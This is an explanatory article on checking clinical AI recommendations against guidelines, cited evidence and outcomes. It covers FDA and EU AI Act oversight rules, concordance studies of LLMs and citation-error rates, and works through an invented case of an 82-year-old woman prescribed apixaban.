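# Verifying clinical AI recommendations through guidelines, evidence links and outcomes

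## What a clinical AI recommendation claims, and who is expected to check it

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or recommendations. Older systems warn of drug interactions or remind doctors that a screening test is due. More recently, clinicians have begun asking questions of large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text that answer in ordinary language. A doctor can describe a patient to an LLM and get a diagnosis, forecast or treatment plan within seconds, and must then decide whether to act on it. The doctor often never learns whether the answer was right, because treatment may alter the outcome, or the outcome may appear years later or never.

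How far a clinician can check a recommendation depends first on what kind of claim it contains.

### Three kinds of claim

A diagnosis is a claim about the patient's present condition, such as whether she has pneumonia when the software produces its answer. Confirming it takes a reference standard, which is the test, event or expert judgement used to score a diagnosis or recommendation as right or wrong. For some conditions this is a biopsy or a heart tracing, and for others it is only the opinion of experienced clinicians. Even a good reference standard can give misleading results under selective verification, which means applying it to only some patients, typically those with a positive result. If only the patients the software flags have a biopsy, nobody counts the cancers it missed, and the software looks better at finding cancer than it is.

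A risk estimate is a claim about the future, such as that a patient has a 15% chance of a stroke in the next year. One patient's outcome is only weak evidence about whether the estimate is right, because having no stroke is nearly as consistent with a risk of 5% or 40% as with 15%. Testing the estimate requires a group of patients. Among 1,000 patients who were each given an estimate of 15%, about 150 should have a stroke within the year, provided that nobody acts on the estimate in the meantime.

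A treatment recommendation is a claim that one option would turn out better than another for the same patient. Nobody observes the counterfactual outcome, which is what would have happened to that patient under the decision not taken. A patient who takes a drug and avoids a stroke might have avoided it without the drug, and a patient who bleeds on the drug might have bled anyway.

The usual way around this is to compare other patients who took the drug with those who did not. Confounding can distort that comparison, because the two groups may also have differed in their risk. If doctors tend to withhold a drug from their frailest patients, the untreated group will do worse partly because it was frailer to begin with. Calling one treatment "better" also involves a value judgement. When a drug prevents strokes but causes bleeds, somebody has to decide how many bleeds are acceptable to prevent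 one stroke, and test results cannot settle that.

A treatment recommendation normally assumes a diagnosis and some estimate of risk, so an error in any of the three kinds of claim can make it wrong. Confirming the diagnosis does not show which treatment is better.

Clinicians therefore rely on substitute checks that do not require the counterfactual outcome. One is guideline concordance, the agreement between a recommendation and what a published clinical guideline advises for that patient. Another is citation support, which is whether a cited source contains evidence for the specific claim that cites it, rather than merely covering the same subject. Readers can check this in some LLM products that use retrieval-augmented generation, a method in which a language model answers from retrieved documents, usually with citations. A clinician can also ask for a second read, in which another clinician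 or system judges the same case. Hospitals that audit many cases often use process measures, which record how staff gave care (such as whether a prescription was correct) rather than what happened to the patient.

### A woman of 82 and a prescription for apixaban

In an invented case, an 82-year-old woman who weighs 70 kg has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that allows clots to form in the heart. If a clot travels to the brain, it causes a stroke. Her creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, is 1.1 mg/dL, and she had a gastrointestinal bleed six weeks ago. An AI system advises her doctor to start apixaban 2.5 mg twice daily. Apixaban is an anticoagulant, a drug that hinders clotting, so it lowers the risk of stroke but raises the risk of bleeding.

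Those are all the facts. The cause of the bleed, for one, is not among them.

The advice fits on one line, but it contains four claims, each with its own alternative:

| Claim in the advice | What it competes with |
| --- | --- |
| Anticoagulate | Giving no anticoagulant |
| Now | Waiting longer after the bleed |
| This drug | Another anticoagulant, such as warfarin |
| This dose | 5 mg twice daily, the other usual dose in atrial fibrillation |

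All four are treatment claims, so each has a counterfactual outcome that nobody will see. The system could be right that she needs an anticoagulant but wrong about the date, or right about the drug but wrong about the dose, so a doctor who checks only whether patients like her should take anticoagulants has checked one claim of the four. The advice also depends on unstated claims of the other two kinds: that she does have atrial fibrillation, that her risk of stroke without treatment is high, and that her risk of another bleed is low enough to accept.

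### The American rule: independent review

Congress dealt with the question of who checks such advice indirectly, while deciding which software counts as a medical device. Devices fall under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which can require a maker to obtain clearance or approval before selling one. The 21st Century Cures Act, which dates from 13 December 2016 according to FDA, took certain decision support out of the definition of a device. The agency's current reading of that exclusion is in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document that does not bind developers. To escape device regulation, software must meet four statutory criteria, all of which concern its intended purpose:

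1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory diagnostic device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as an electrocardiograph.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as studies and guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
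4. Its maker intends it to let that professional "independently review the basis" of whatever it recommends.

Under the fourth criterion, the professional should be able to review the basis for a recommendation, so that the maker does not intend anyone to "rely primarily" on the software when diagnosing or treating an individual patient. The criterion concerns whether the software makes this review possible and does not oblige a clinician to carry it out. Software that fails a criterion is still lawful, but the FDA oversees it as a device. The law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes the result as a split between "non-device" and "device" decision support.

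The FDA issued revised guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January with a minor correction. The revision moved the limit on time-critical decisions from the third criterion to the fourth, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), another law firm's summary. The FDA reasons that a clinician facing an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation, so software for such decisions cannot meet the fourth criterion, which concerns independent review. For this reason, a sepsis alarm counts as a device. Covington also notes that the FDA has still not defined "time-critical".

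The FDA recommends that developers, including those of proprietary software, tell clinicians which users and patients the software is intended for, identify its input data, and describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm, including the data behind it and the results of clinical studies. The output should also show what is known and unknown about the individual patient, including any missing values.

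Two of the FDA's examples are programs that search a database of clinical studies and rank approved drugs for a particular patient. The first, for cancer, meets the fourth criterion because the clinician can see how the developer selected the studies, open the full reports, read a short note on the strength of each, and see which studies most closely match the patient. The second, for depression, discloses its inputs and gives the clinician plenty of time, but it does not provide the full reports or identify the closest matches, so the FDA considers it a device.

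In another of the examples, software that reads an electrocardiogram to detect atrial fibrillation is a device because it analyses a signal. Software that takes the diagnosis from an existing report and gives the clinician a prioritised list of treatments meets the third criterion, and could go unregulated if it met the others. The boundary therefore depends heavily on the type of input and on urgency, not on how hard the claim is to confirm. The FDA may leave the ranking of treatments to the clinician's own review even though it rests on outcomes that nobody observes, whereas a detected arrhythmia can be checked against a reference standard. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it still oversees predictions for the next 24 hours.

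The apixaban advice is a less clear case, because it recommends one drug at one dose, whereas the third criterion is written for software that offers options. The FDA treats a specific treatment directive as failing that criterion, but it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies. Its example is software that recommends a specific antibiotic for a clinician to consider. The advice for the 82-year-old woman closely resembles that example only if apixaban 2.5 mg twice daily, started now, is the only appropriate option, which is close to what her doctor is trying to find out. It is also unclear how an LLM would satisfy the fourth criterion. None of the FDA's examples mentions an LLM, and Covington lists AI among the subjects the guidance does not address.

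### The European rule: human oversight

In the United States, software is more likely to avoid regulation if its users can review the basis for its recommendations. The European Union's AI Act instead requires human oversight of systems that it classes as high-risk. The wording now in force is in the European Commission's *Article 14*, consolidated to 27 July 2026. Providers, the companies that develop the systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. They must build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer (here the hospital or practice) to put in place, or do both.

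The article then lists what the overseer must be in a position to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice without enough checking, even when it is wrong. The FDA divides the resulting errors into errors of commission, where a clinician follows incorrect advice, and errors of omission, where a clinician fails to act because no prompt came. The European duty on automation bias is narrow. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* describes the Act as requiring providers to enable awareness of the bias and dividing responsibility for reducing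 it unevenly between providers and deployers.

Article 14 contains one stricter rule, for remote biometric identification. Two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work. The article does not require this in medicine, where a single doctor may accept or reject the output.

Most AI-based decision support that legally counts as a medical device will come under the duty. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that a system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and European device law requires an outside body to assess it. The vast majority of AI-enabled devices need such an assessment. Certain low-risk devices that manufacturers certify themselves may fall outside the duty, and a system that is not a medical device does not become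 high-risk under this rule.

The duty does not yet apply, however. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028 as the start for high-risk AI in regulated products, including medical devices, and 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III of the Act. The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the start to these dates. It also lets the Commission limit particular AI Act requirements where device law already gives equivalent protection.

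Further changes may come before 2028. On 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's public health committee adopted its position on a reform of the device rules by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions. According to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, the committee wants to remove requirements that the AI Act and device law both impose on AI-based devices, and to ensure that health institutions have rules on human oversight of high-risk ones. The German testing association TÜV-Verband warned the same day that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. The position still needed a plenary vote, due in the session of 14 to 17 December, followed by negotiation with the member states.

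### What both rules assume

The American criterion and the European duty differ in scope and legal force, but both rest on the assumption that a clinician who can see the basis of a recommendation, has time to consider it and is free to overrule it can tell whether it is right for the patient. Both depend on clinicians following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, which is called appropriate reliance. Whether clinicians do catch wrong advice under these conditions is an empirical question. In the apixaban case, the doctor would have to judge all four claims on the day of the prescription, before any outcome is known.

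## Comparing a recommendation with clinical guidelines

In a clinical guideline, a professional society or public body reviews the evidence on a condition and recommends how to manage it. A doctor can use the patient's details to find what the guideline recommends and compare that with the AI's advice before the patient leaves the room. The advice may match the guideline or differ from it, or the guideline may not cover the question.

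### Making the comparison

The doctor has to find the current version of the guideline that applies, then find the recommendation in it whose conditions match the patient. The doctor then has to read that recommendation and its grades before comparing it with the AI's advice.

Letting an AI system choose the guideline is risky because it may name one that doesn't exist. *Guideline-Incorporated Large Language Model-Driven Evaluation of Medical Records Using MedCheckLLM* (Schubert, Soyka and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that reads a medical record, proposes a guideline and checks the record against it. GPT-4 proposed a guideline that existed for 12 of 17 simulated headache reports, and Claude-3 for 10. The researchers therefore left the final choice of guideline to a human expert.

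Whether a recommendation matches a guideline can also depend on which edition is used. *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations* (Siepmann, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) includes a fictional patient, a 36-year-old man with chronic hepatitis B, raised liver enzymes and 3,000 units of viral DNA per millilitre of blood. The World Health Organization (WHO) set the treatment threshold for such patients at 20,000 units in 2015 and lowered it to 2,000 in 2024. Advice to treat him would therefore match the 2024 guideline but not the 2015 one.

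American heart guidelines give each recommendation two grades, a class and a level. The class shows how strongly the committee favours the action. Class 1 means the action is recommended, 2a that it is reasonable, 2b that it may be reasonable, and 3 that it has no benefit or causes harm. The level describes the evidence. Level A requires high-quality evidence, normally from more than one randomised trial (a study that assigns treatments by chance). Level B-R means weaker randomised evidence, B-NR means non-randomised studies, and C means limited data or expert opinion.

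The American guideline that applies to the 82-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation is Joglar's *2023 Guideline for the Diagnosis and Management of Atrial Fibrillation* (2024). The American College of Cardiology (ACC) still listed that edition on its website in August 2026.

The dose is the easiest of the four claims to check, because the rule is numerical. The apixaban label, FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, in its revision of April 2025, gives 5 mg twice daily as the recommended dose in atrial fibrillation. It lowers the dose to 2.5 mg for patients who meet at least two of three criteria:

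- age of 80 or more (she is 82, so she meets this one);
- weight of 60 kg or less (she weighs 70 kg);
- creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL or more (hers is 1.1).

She meets only one criterion and the rule requires two for the lower dose, so the label dose is 5 mg and the AI system's 2.5 mg doesn't match it. Joglar gives the same rule. The one exception is that the FDA label also halves the 5 mg dose for patients who take certain drugs that raise apixaban levels, such as ketoconazole or ritonavir. The case includes no medication list, so her doctor would have to ask whether she takes any of these drugs.

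According to PrescriberPoint's *Apixaban Prescribing Information*, a reprint of the label, the evidence for apixaban in atrial fibrillation came from ARISTOTLE, a trial against warfarin that used the same two-of-three dose rule. A patient like this woman would have received 5 mg in the apixaban group, so the trial gives no direct evidence that 2.5 mg would protect her from a stroke. A past bleed is not among the criteria for the lower dose, though a doctor or a model might choose that dose because of her recent one.

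Confusing apixaban with other drugs could produce the same error. Her kidneys clear about 44 mL of blood per minute by the standard Cockcroft–Gault formula, which uses age, weight, sex and creatinine. At that level, Joglar's dosing table lowers the dose of two related anticoagulants, edoxaban and rivaroxaban, but the apixaban dose still depends on the two-of-three rule.

Whether to anticoagulate her now is much harder to check. Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle (free trial)*, a pocket edition of the guideline, grades restarting anticoagulants after major gastrointestinal bleeding as class 2b, level B-NR. Restarting may be reasonable once clinicians have corrected any reversible cause of the bleed and a multidisciplinary team has reweighed the long-term benefits and risks with the patient. On the same page, reversing warfarin with a clotting-factor concentrate during life-threatening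 bleeding is graded class 1, level A.

This recommendation depends on whether her bleed was major, what caused it and whether she was taking an anticoagulant at the time, but the case includes none of these facts. The recommendation also gives no waiting period. The guideline does give one for bleeding inside the skull, which NursingCenter (2025), in a summary for nurses, lists as a possible delay of four to eight weeks. At six weeks the woman would fall within that range, but it is for a different kind of bleed, so it does not apply to her.

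The guideline prefers direct anticoagulants, such as apixaban, to warfarin for patients with moderate kidney disease, and the patient's clearance of 44 would put her in that range if it persisted. The recommendation therefore matches the guideline reasonably well on the drug but clearly differs on the dose, and the comparison gives no firm answer on whether to start now.

### How much a match or mismatch tells the doctor

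Suppose that 80% of an AI system's recommendations are right. Suppose also that 90% of the right ones match the guideline, and that 40% of the wrong ones match it too. These three figures are assumptions for the sake of the arithmetic. Nobody could easily measure them for treatment advice, because the counterfactual outcomes are missing. For 100 recommendations they give:

| | Right | Wrong | Total | Share right |
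| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matches the guideline | 72 | 8 | 80 | 90% |
| Does not match | 8 | 12 | 20 | 40% |
| All | 80 | 20 | 100 | 80% |

A match with the guideline raises the chance that the advice is right from 80% to 90%. The gain is modest because right advice is only 2.25 times as likely to match as wrong advice (90% against 40%). A mismatch lowers the chance much more, from 80% to 40%.

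Even so, in 8 of the 20 mismatches, the AI system is right and the guideline is wrong for that patient. A mismatch alone isn't enough to determine which of the two is wrong, and a doctor who rejected every mismatched recommendation would discard eight good ones to avoid twelve bad ones. The table also leaves out mismatches that occur because the doctor opened the wrong guideline or misread the patient's chart.

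The eight wrong recommendations that match the guidelines might apply a guideline that is itself mistaken, or one that is sound for most patients but not for the patient being treated. A doctor who accepts every recommendation that matches will act on all eight.

The result also depends on how often the AI system is right. If only half of its recommendations were right and the other two assumptions stayed the same, a recommendation that matched the guideline would have a 69% chance of being right, and one that didn't match would have a 14% chance.

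### Measured concordance

Researchers measured this kind of agreement before hospitals began using LLMs. Watson for Oncology, which IBM developed with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center during the 2010s, ranked treatment options for cancer patients. Hospitals in several countries compared its rankings with the decisions of their tumour boards, the panels of specialists who decide on cancer treatment. Agreement varied by cancer type and country, partly because local guidelines and available drugs differed. Agreement with a tumour board did not show that patients fared better, and IBM later dropped the product.

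The hepatitis B study is a cleaner test of whether an LLM follows a given document. The WHO published its new guideline on 29 March 2024, after GPT-4's training data ended. On 3 and 4 April, Siepmann and colleagues gave GPT-4 five invented cases, each designed to have different answers under the 2015 and 2024 guidelines. They asked every question first without the new guideline and then with it attached. Seven physicians judged that, on average, 51% of the answers agreed with the 2024 guideline without the document and 91% with it.

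Without the attachment, GPT-4 mostly followed the 2015 guideline, so much of the gap reflects an outdated source rather than poor reasoning about the patient. The sample was small, with seven raters judging five cases for a total of 35 judgements per condition, and the raters agreed only moderately (a coefficient of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement). Each question also named the WHO guideline, so GPT-4 never had to work out which document applied.

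In *A multi-query, multimodal, receiver-augmented solution to extract contemporary cardiology guideline information*, Radke, Diller and colleagues (2025) tested retrieval on a larger scale. Their system searches the European Society of Cardiology's guidelines, including tables and flowcharts, passes the ten most useful items to an LLM and instructs it to answer from those alone. On 306 multiple-choice questions for a European cardiology exam, it scored 73.5%, against 62.3% for GPT-4 and 44.0% for GPT-3.5 without retrieval. The gain over GPT-4 varied by topic. The system scored 63.0% against 46.4% on heart rhythm disorders, the two scored the same on heart failure, and GPT-4 did better on sports cardiology.

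The system still got 81 of the 306 questions wrong when it had access to the guidelines. Radke and colleagues attribute some of its errors to misunderstood case descriptions and to specialised terms that the search handled badly. A multiple-choice exam is also easier than practice in one respect, because the question writers have already selected the relevant facts and limited the options to a few.

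*Do ChatGPT and Gemini Provide Appropriate Recommendations* (Ohlsen, Pirkle and colleagues, 2025) tested both models on 11 American recommendations for knee ligament and meniscus injuries, reworded as questions a patient might ask. Two senior residents rated the answers. ChatGPT agreed with 9 of the 11 recommendations (82%) and Gemini with 8 (73%). The researchers write that neither model contradicted a recommendation graded strong, but their table shows Gemini disagreeing with the strong recommendation on when to operate.

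All three studies used tidy questions, whereas Roeschl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Limitations of Large Language Models*, used the records of 80 real patients with severe aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. A "heart team" of cardiologists, surgeons and other specialists in Berlin had assigned 24 of them to open surgery and 56 to a replacement valve delivered by catheter. The researchers asked nine LLMs to choose between these treatments for each patient. They supplied either the original reports (such as discharge letters and scans) or a short summary prepared by physicians, each with and without a summary of the European guideline, and repeated every query ten times.

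The results are given as Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Percentage agreement would mislead here, because a program that always chose the catheter valve would agree with the team in 70% of cases but have a kappa of 0.

| What the models received | Kappa with the heart team |
| --- | --- |
| Original reports | −0.47 to 0.22 |
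| Physicians' summaries plus guideline text | −0.02 to 0.63 |

Adding guideline text to the original reports made little difference for most models, although the score of the best one, DeepSeek-R1, rose from 0.22 to 0.40. Most of the improvement came with the physicians' summaries. The models therefore seem to have struggled mainly with matching the patient to the guideline, and less with knowing what the guideline says.

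PaLM 2, with the guideline text in its prompt, recommended a catheter valve for a 56-year-old man on the grounds that he was severely frail and had already had heart surgery. Both claims were false; his surgical risk was very low and his only other illness was high blood pressure. The guideline does favour a catheter valve for patients at high surgical risk, so a doctor who compared the model's stated reasoning with the guideline would have found a match. The comparison only works if the doctor takes the patient's details from the chart rather than from the AI system's account.

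Roeschl and colleagues also wrote a simple program that followed the guideline's flowchart. It outperformed every LLM that worked from the original reports. The best LLMs matched it only when given the guideline text and the physicians' summaries, by which point a physician had already done the laborious part of the task.

The low scores may not generalize, because the reports were in German, the sample came from one hospital, and newer models have replaced those in the study. *AI-Automated Risk Operative Stratification for Severe Aortic Stenosis* reports 90% concordance with heart-team decisions for 231 patients, using a commercial LLM that reasoned from the guideline. But people verified all the extracted data by hand before the comparison, which removed the kind of error that affected PaLM 2's output. The paper calls for validation against clinical outcomes before anyone considers using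 the method.

The studies also differ in their standard of comparison. The hepatitis and orthopaedic studies scored answers against a guideline, whereas the valve studies scored them against the decisions of a team of doctors. These standards can disagree, because a team may have good reasons to depart from the guideline. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Treatment Decision-Making* compared OpenAI's o1 with a heart team's decisions for 128 patients with coronary disease, and the model chose bypass surgery for 82% of the patients the team had sent for it. Siepmann and colleagues note that published accuracy figures for LLM treatment advice in digestive diseases range from 6.4% to 91.4%, which they attribute partly to the lack of an agreed definition of accuracy.

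Attaching the guideline raises concordance, but it also makes a later comparison with the same guideline less informative. An LLM that works from a document tends to make errors that look consistent with it, such as applying a real recommendation to a patient it doesn't cover. Suppose this raised the share of wrong recommendations that match the guideline from 40% to 70%, with the other assumptions unchanged. A matching recommendation would then have an 84% chance of being right instead of 90%, barely above the 80% chance before the comparison.

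### Systems that copy the guideline word for word

An LLM that rewrites a guideline in its own words can change a dose or drop a condition along the way. Ive, Jozsa and colleagues (2026), in *SafeLLM*, a preprint, avoid this by not letting the model write the answer. Their most reliable method for short guidelines works as follows:

1. The model picks one guideline from a list.
2. Software numbers the lines of that guideline and passes them to the model with the clinician's question.
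3. The model replies with line numbers.
4. An ordinary program prints those lines exactly as they stand in the guideline.

This removes invented wording completely, but the model can still choose the wrong guideline, choose irrelevant lines or leave out a line that matters. Three of the paper's co-authors, all clinicians, reviewed the answers to 96 questions on acute care at a London hospital. They judged 4 answers (4.2%) irrelevant. They found no major omissions, but 8.3% of answers had minor ones and 29% contained more than the question required.

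The surplus text is useful. The researchers also tried a prompt that asked for the smallest set of sentences that would answer the question and include anything critical for safety. The resulting answers were shorter, but 16.7% of them had major omissions. Complete answers include more surplus text when the guideline is longer. On long national guidelines, one model's line selections averaged 441 words, while the reference answers averaged 28.

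Radke and colleagues chose a compromise in which the LLM writes an answer and the system shows the unaltered source passages on a separate page. The answer's wording may still contain errors, but a doctor can find them by comparing it with the passages.

Copying might not help the doctor in the apixaban case. Ive and colleagues used only running text, not tables or flowcharts, and the two-of-three rule in Joglar is in a table footnote. Ive and colleagues also assume that a question on an acute ward usually concerns one main problem, so one guideline is enough. The woman has two problems, an irregular heart rhythm and a recent bleed. Even if the right line is on the screen, someone still has to count how many criteria she meets.

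### Weak evidence and conflicting guidelines

A guideline recommendation can look authoritative but rest on little evidence. In the Guideline Central edition, only one of the five recommendations on active bleeding and its reversal has level A evidence. Joglar's recommendations for patients with kidney disease fall from class 1 for moderate disease to 2a for severe disease and 2b for kidney failure or dialysis. The main trials of the direct anticoagulants excluded patients on dialysis, so the committee had the least evidence for some of the sickest patients.

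A match with a guideline is less informative when the evidence behind the guideline is weaker. If a poorly supported guideline agreed with 70% of the AI's right advice and 60% of its wrong advice (again, invented figures), the advice would have an 82% chance of being right after a match and a 75% chance after a mismatch, so the doctor would learn almost nothing from the comparison.

The choice of questions in a concordance study can hide this problem. Ohlsen and colleagues excluded every recommendation graded "limited" or "consensus". They dropped an entire guideline, on the joint disorder osteochondritis dissecans, because only one of its recommendations was graded strong or moderate. Their figures of 82% and 73% therefore apply to questions with comparatively good evidence, and doctors are more likely to want help with the others.

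Most guidelines deal with one illness at a time, which makes it harder to check recommendations for patients with several. Antiplatelet drugs such as aspirin are the standard treatment for symptomatic narrowing of the leg arteries, and the 2016 American guideline on that disease advises against anticoagulants for patients in general. The atrial fibrillation guideline (Joglar) recommends anticoagulants for patients at sufficient risk of stroke. An AI system could recommend both drugs to a patient with both diseases and cite a guideline for each. Joglar cites a registry in which patients with atrial fibrillation and vascular disease who took both had about 2.3 times the bleeding rate of those who took an anticoagulant alone, with no fewer heart attacks or strokes. Confounding may explain part of this result. Joglar considers an anticoagulant alone reasonable for patients with stable artery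 disease, but this is a moderate-strength recommendation (class 2a) based on non-randomised evidence, and Joglar notes that trials are lacking.

Guidelines can also go out of date between editions. The *2023 ACC/AHA/ACCP/HRS Guideline for the Diagnosis and Management of Atrial Fibrillation* draws on a literature search conducted between 12 May and 3 November 2022, according to its abstract. By late 2026, the evidence behind this edition, still the current one, was about four years old. An AI system with access to newer trials could be right to recommend something different. Ohlsen and colleagues raise the same possibility about their 2022 ligament guideline.

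Current guidelines sometimes conflict. American guidelines have defined high blood pressure as 130/80 mmHg or above since 2017, while European ones use a threshold of 140/90. A system that diagnoses high blood pressure in someone with repeated readings of 135/85 therefore matches the American guidelines and contradicts the European ones. Similarly, apixaban might be reasonable for patients on dialysis under the American guideline, but in Australia dialysis is a contraindication. The result of the check then depends on which document the doctor consults, and the doctor can usually justify the choice by where the patient lives. For some questions, no guideline exists.

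A common reply to these objections is that guidelines were never meant to bind doctors in every case. A doctor who departs from one can record the reason for colleagues to review later. For the 20 mismatches in the worked example, a written reason would help reviewers separate the eight good departures from the twelve bad ones. Colleagues can assess a reason such as "Stroke risk very high, cause of bleed treated, gastroenterologist agrees", but "AI recommended it" gives them no clinical reasoning to assess.

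Hospitals can compare recommendations with guidelines using records they already keep. The Berlin heart team records each patient's relevant characteristics and the final decision on a standard form, which allowed Roeschl and colleagues to review past decisions for departures from the guideline. They found no substantial ones. Software could do part of this work, but not yet all of it. Schubert and colleagues built a tool that, with GPT-4, correctly judged 87% of checklist items in simulated records and 77% in records that physicians had written. A human expert still verified the results.

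This kind of review only covers cases where somebody noticed a mismatch. Reviewers would have no reason to look at the eight wrong recommendations that agreed with the guideline, because there would be no departure to record.

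## Tracing a recommendation to the published literature

When no guideline covers a clinical question, or when an AI system has a good reason to depart from the guideline that applies, the doctor can look at the studies the system cites. Unlike the patient's outcome, these are available on the day of the decision. But a reference list alone gives little assurance, because an LLM can attach a respectable-looking source to almost any sentence.

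### How an answer gets its citations

An LLM can write references without looking anything up. It predicts the words of a reference as it does any other text, so it may combine a real journal with a plausible title and the names of researchers who never wrote such a paper.

Products for clinicians often use retrieval-augmented generation instead. One of the best known is OpenEvidence, which nearly two-thirds of American physicians use, according to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence adds real-time evidence quality grading to AI*. The user types a question in ordinary language, with details of the patient if needed, and gets a summary of the research with a linked list of references, as a product review titled *OpenEvidence* describes. Products differ in their internal design, but most follow roughly these steps:

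1. Retrieval: the software has already split its documents into passages and converted each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the question in the same way and looks for passages with similar numbers.
2. Ranking: it sorts those passages and keeps the few that seem most useful.
3. Generation: the LLM receives the question and the chosen passages, and writes an answer.
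4. Attachment: the LLM, or a separate program, links sentences in the answer to sources.

In *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026) describe a fairly typical setup. They cut cancer guidelines into overlapping passages of 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and gave the LLM the seven passages closest to the question. They chose seven after trying between three and ten, because fewer left out useful information and more brought in irrelevant text.

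Every step can introduce an error. Di Bello and Angioni (2026), in *Evidence-like error and physician responsibility in retrieval-augmented clinical artificial intelligence*, list several kinds, which would look like this in a question about apixaban:

| Step | Possible error | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retrieval | The software finds an outdated or unsuitable document | An old edition of the guideline |
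| Ranking | It keeps one passage and drops the next | The 2.5 mg dose without the criteria for using it |
| Generation | The LLM strengthens or alters what it read | "May be reasonable" becomes "is recommended" |
| Attachment | The source covers the subject but not the claim | A paper on apixaban that never mentions the 2.5 mg dose |

The LLM may also ignore a passage it was given and answer from older information learned in training. Di Bello and Angioni consider drug information especially risky, because labels contain similar names, tables that software reads badly, and restrictions spread over several sections. If a model misses the word "not" in a restriction, it can present a warning as advice. They argue from experience and do not measure how often these errors happen.

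### A citation for the apixaban advice

Peng and Feng (2026), in *When fluency outpaces provenance*, divide the check into three questions: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's situation and intended action. They argue that the usual display of citations often shows only whether the source exists, and not always reliably.

Suppose the AI system supports its advice for the 82-year-old woman with this invented sentence: "In patients aged 80 or over, apixaban 2.5 mg twice daily prevents more strokes than warfarin and causes less bleeding." It cites a real paper, *Apixaban versus Warfarin in Patients with Atrial Fibrillation* by Granger and colleagues (2011), which reports the ARISTOTLE trial.

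### Does the source exist?

Her doctor can check this in about a minute by searching for the title in PubMed, the main free index of medical papers. The paper exists, and the doctor can easily confirm its authors, journal and year there.

Early LLMs often cited papers that did not exist. A 2024 comparison, *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews*, found that GPT-3.5 invented 39.6% of its references, GPT-4 28.6% and Google's Bard 91.4%.

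Newer models still invent references when they have to answer from memory. In *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, Seifi and Seyfi (2026) tested GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 on 10 March 2026 with web search switched off. They asked each model for ten recent references on each of ten topics in the intensive care of brain injuries, and told it not to make anything up. Two specialists who did not know which model had produced each reference then searched for all 300. They found errors in 55.0% of the references and could not find the paper at all for 28.3%. DeepSeek-V3 invented 8% of its references, GPT-5.3 27% and Grok-4 50%.

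Of the ten topics, how to reverse drugs like apixaban in patients with bleeding in the brain had the lowest error rate, with mistakes in 11 of 30 references. However, ten references per model are too few to rank the topics confidently.

An identifier, such as a PubMed number or a DOI (a permanent code that leads to one article), makes invented references easier to catch. Seifi and Seyfi found 85 invented references, of which 46 had no identifier and only three had one that they recorded as working. A doctor who trusted a reference only after following its identifier would have wrongly trusted those three. The doctor would also have doubted some real papers, because 26% of the references that were not invented lacked an identifier too.

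Web search changes the kind of error. In August 2026 Shin and colleagues posted a preprint, summarised in Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026), for which Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote 270 review articles on cardiology with web search switched on. The researchers compared all 8,050 references with PubMed and found problems in these shares:

| Model | Problematic references |
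| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.6% |

In 77% of the errors, a valid PubMed number led to a different article from the one in the reference. Only 0.6% were complete inventions. At each model's error rate, a typical review, with about 30 references, would contain three or four errors if GPT-5.5 wrote it and about nine if either of the other two models did.

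A doctor who clicks a link with the wrong article number reaches a real paper and may check no further. Comparing the title on the screen with the title in the reference would reveal the error. Yesil Science describes these errors as real papers cited for claims they don't contain, but a wrong number is a narrower fault, because the intended paper may exist and support the claim. In that case, the doctor has lost time but has not been misled about the evidence.

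The error rate did not differ significantly between heavily and lightly studied topics, but the P value was 0.052, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the result is weak evidence that popular topics are no safer. Error rates also vary by product. Shi's preprint *Citation Hallucination Determines Success* reports that six AI systems that write medical research papers invented between 2.9% and 36.8% of their references.

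A real paper can also contain invented references. Topaz and colleagues at Columbia University and elsewhere searched 2.47 million biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. They found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 of them, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. The rate rose from about four per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026. The researchers suspect LLMs but do not rule out other causes, such as businesses that sell fake papers.

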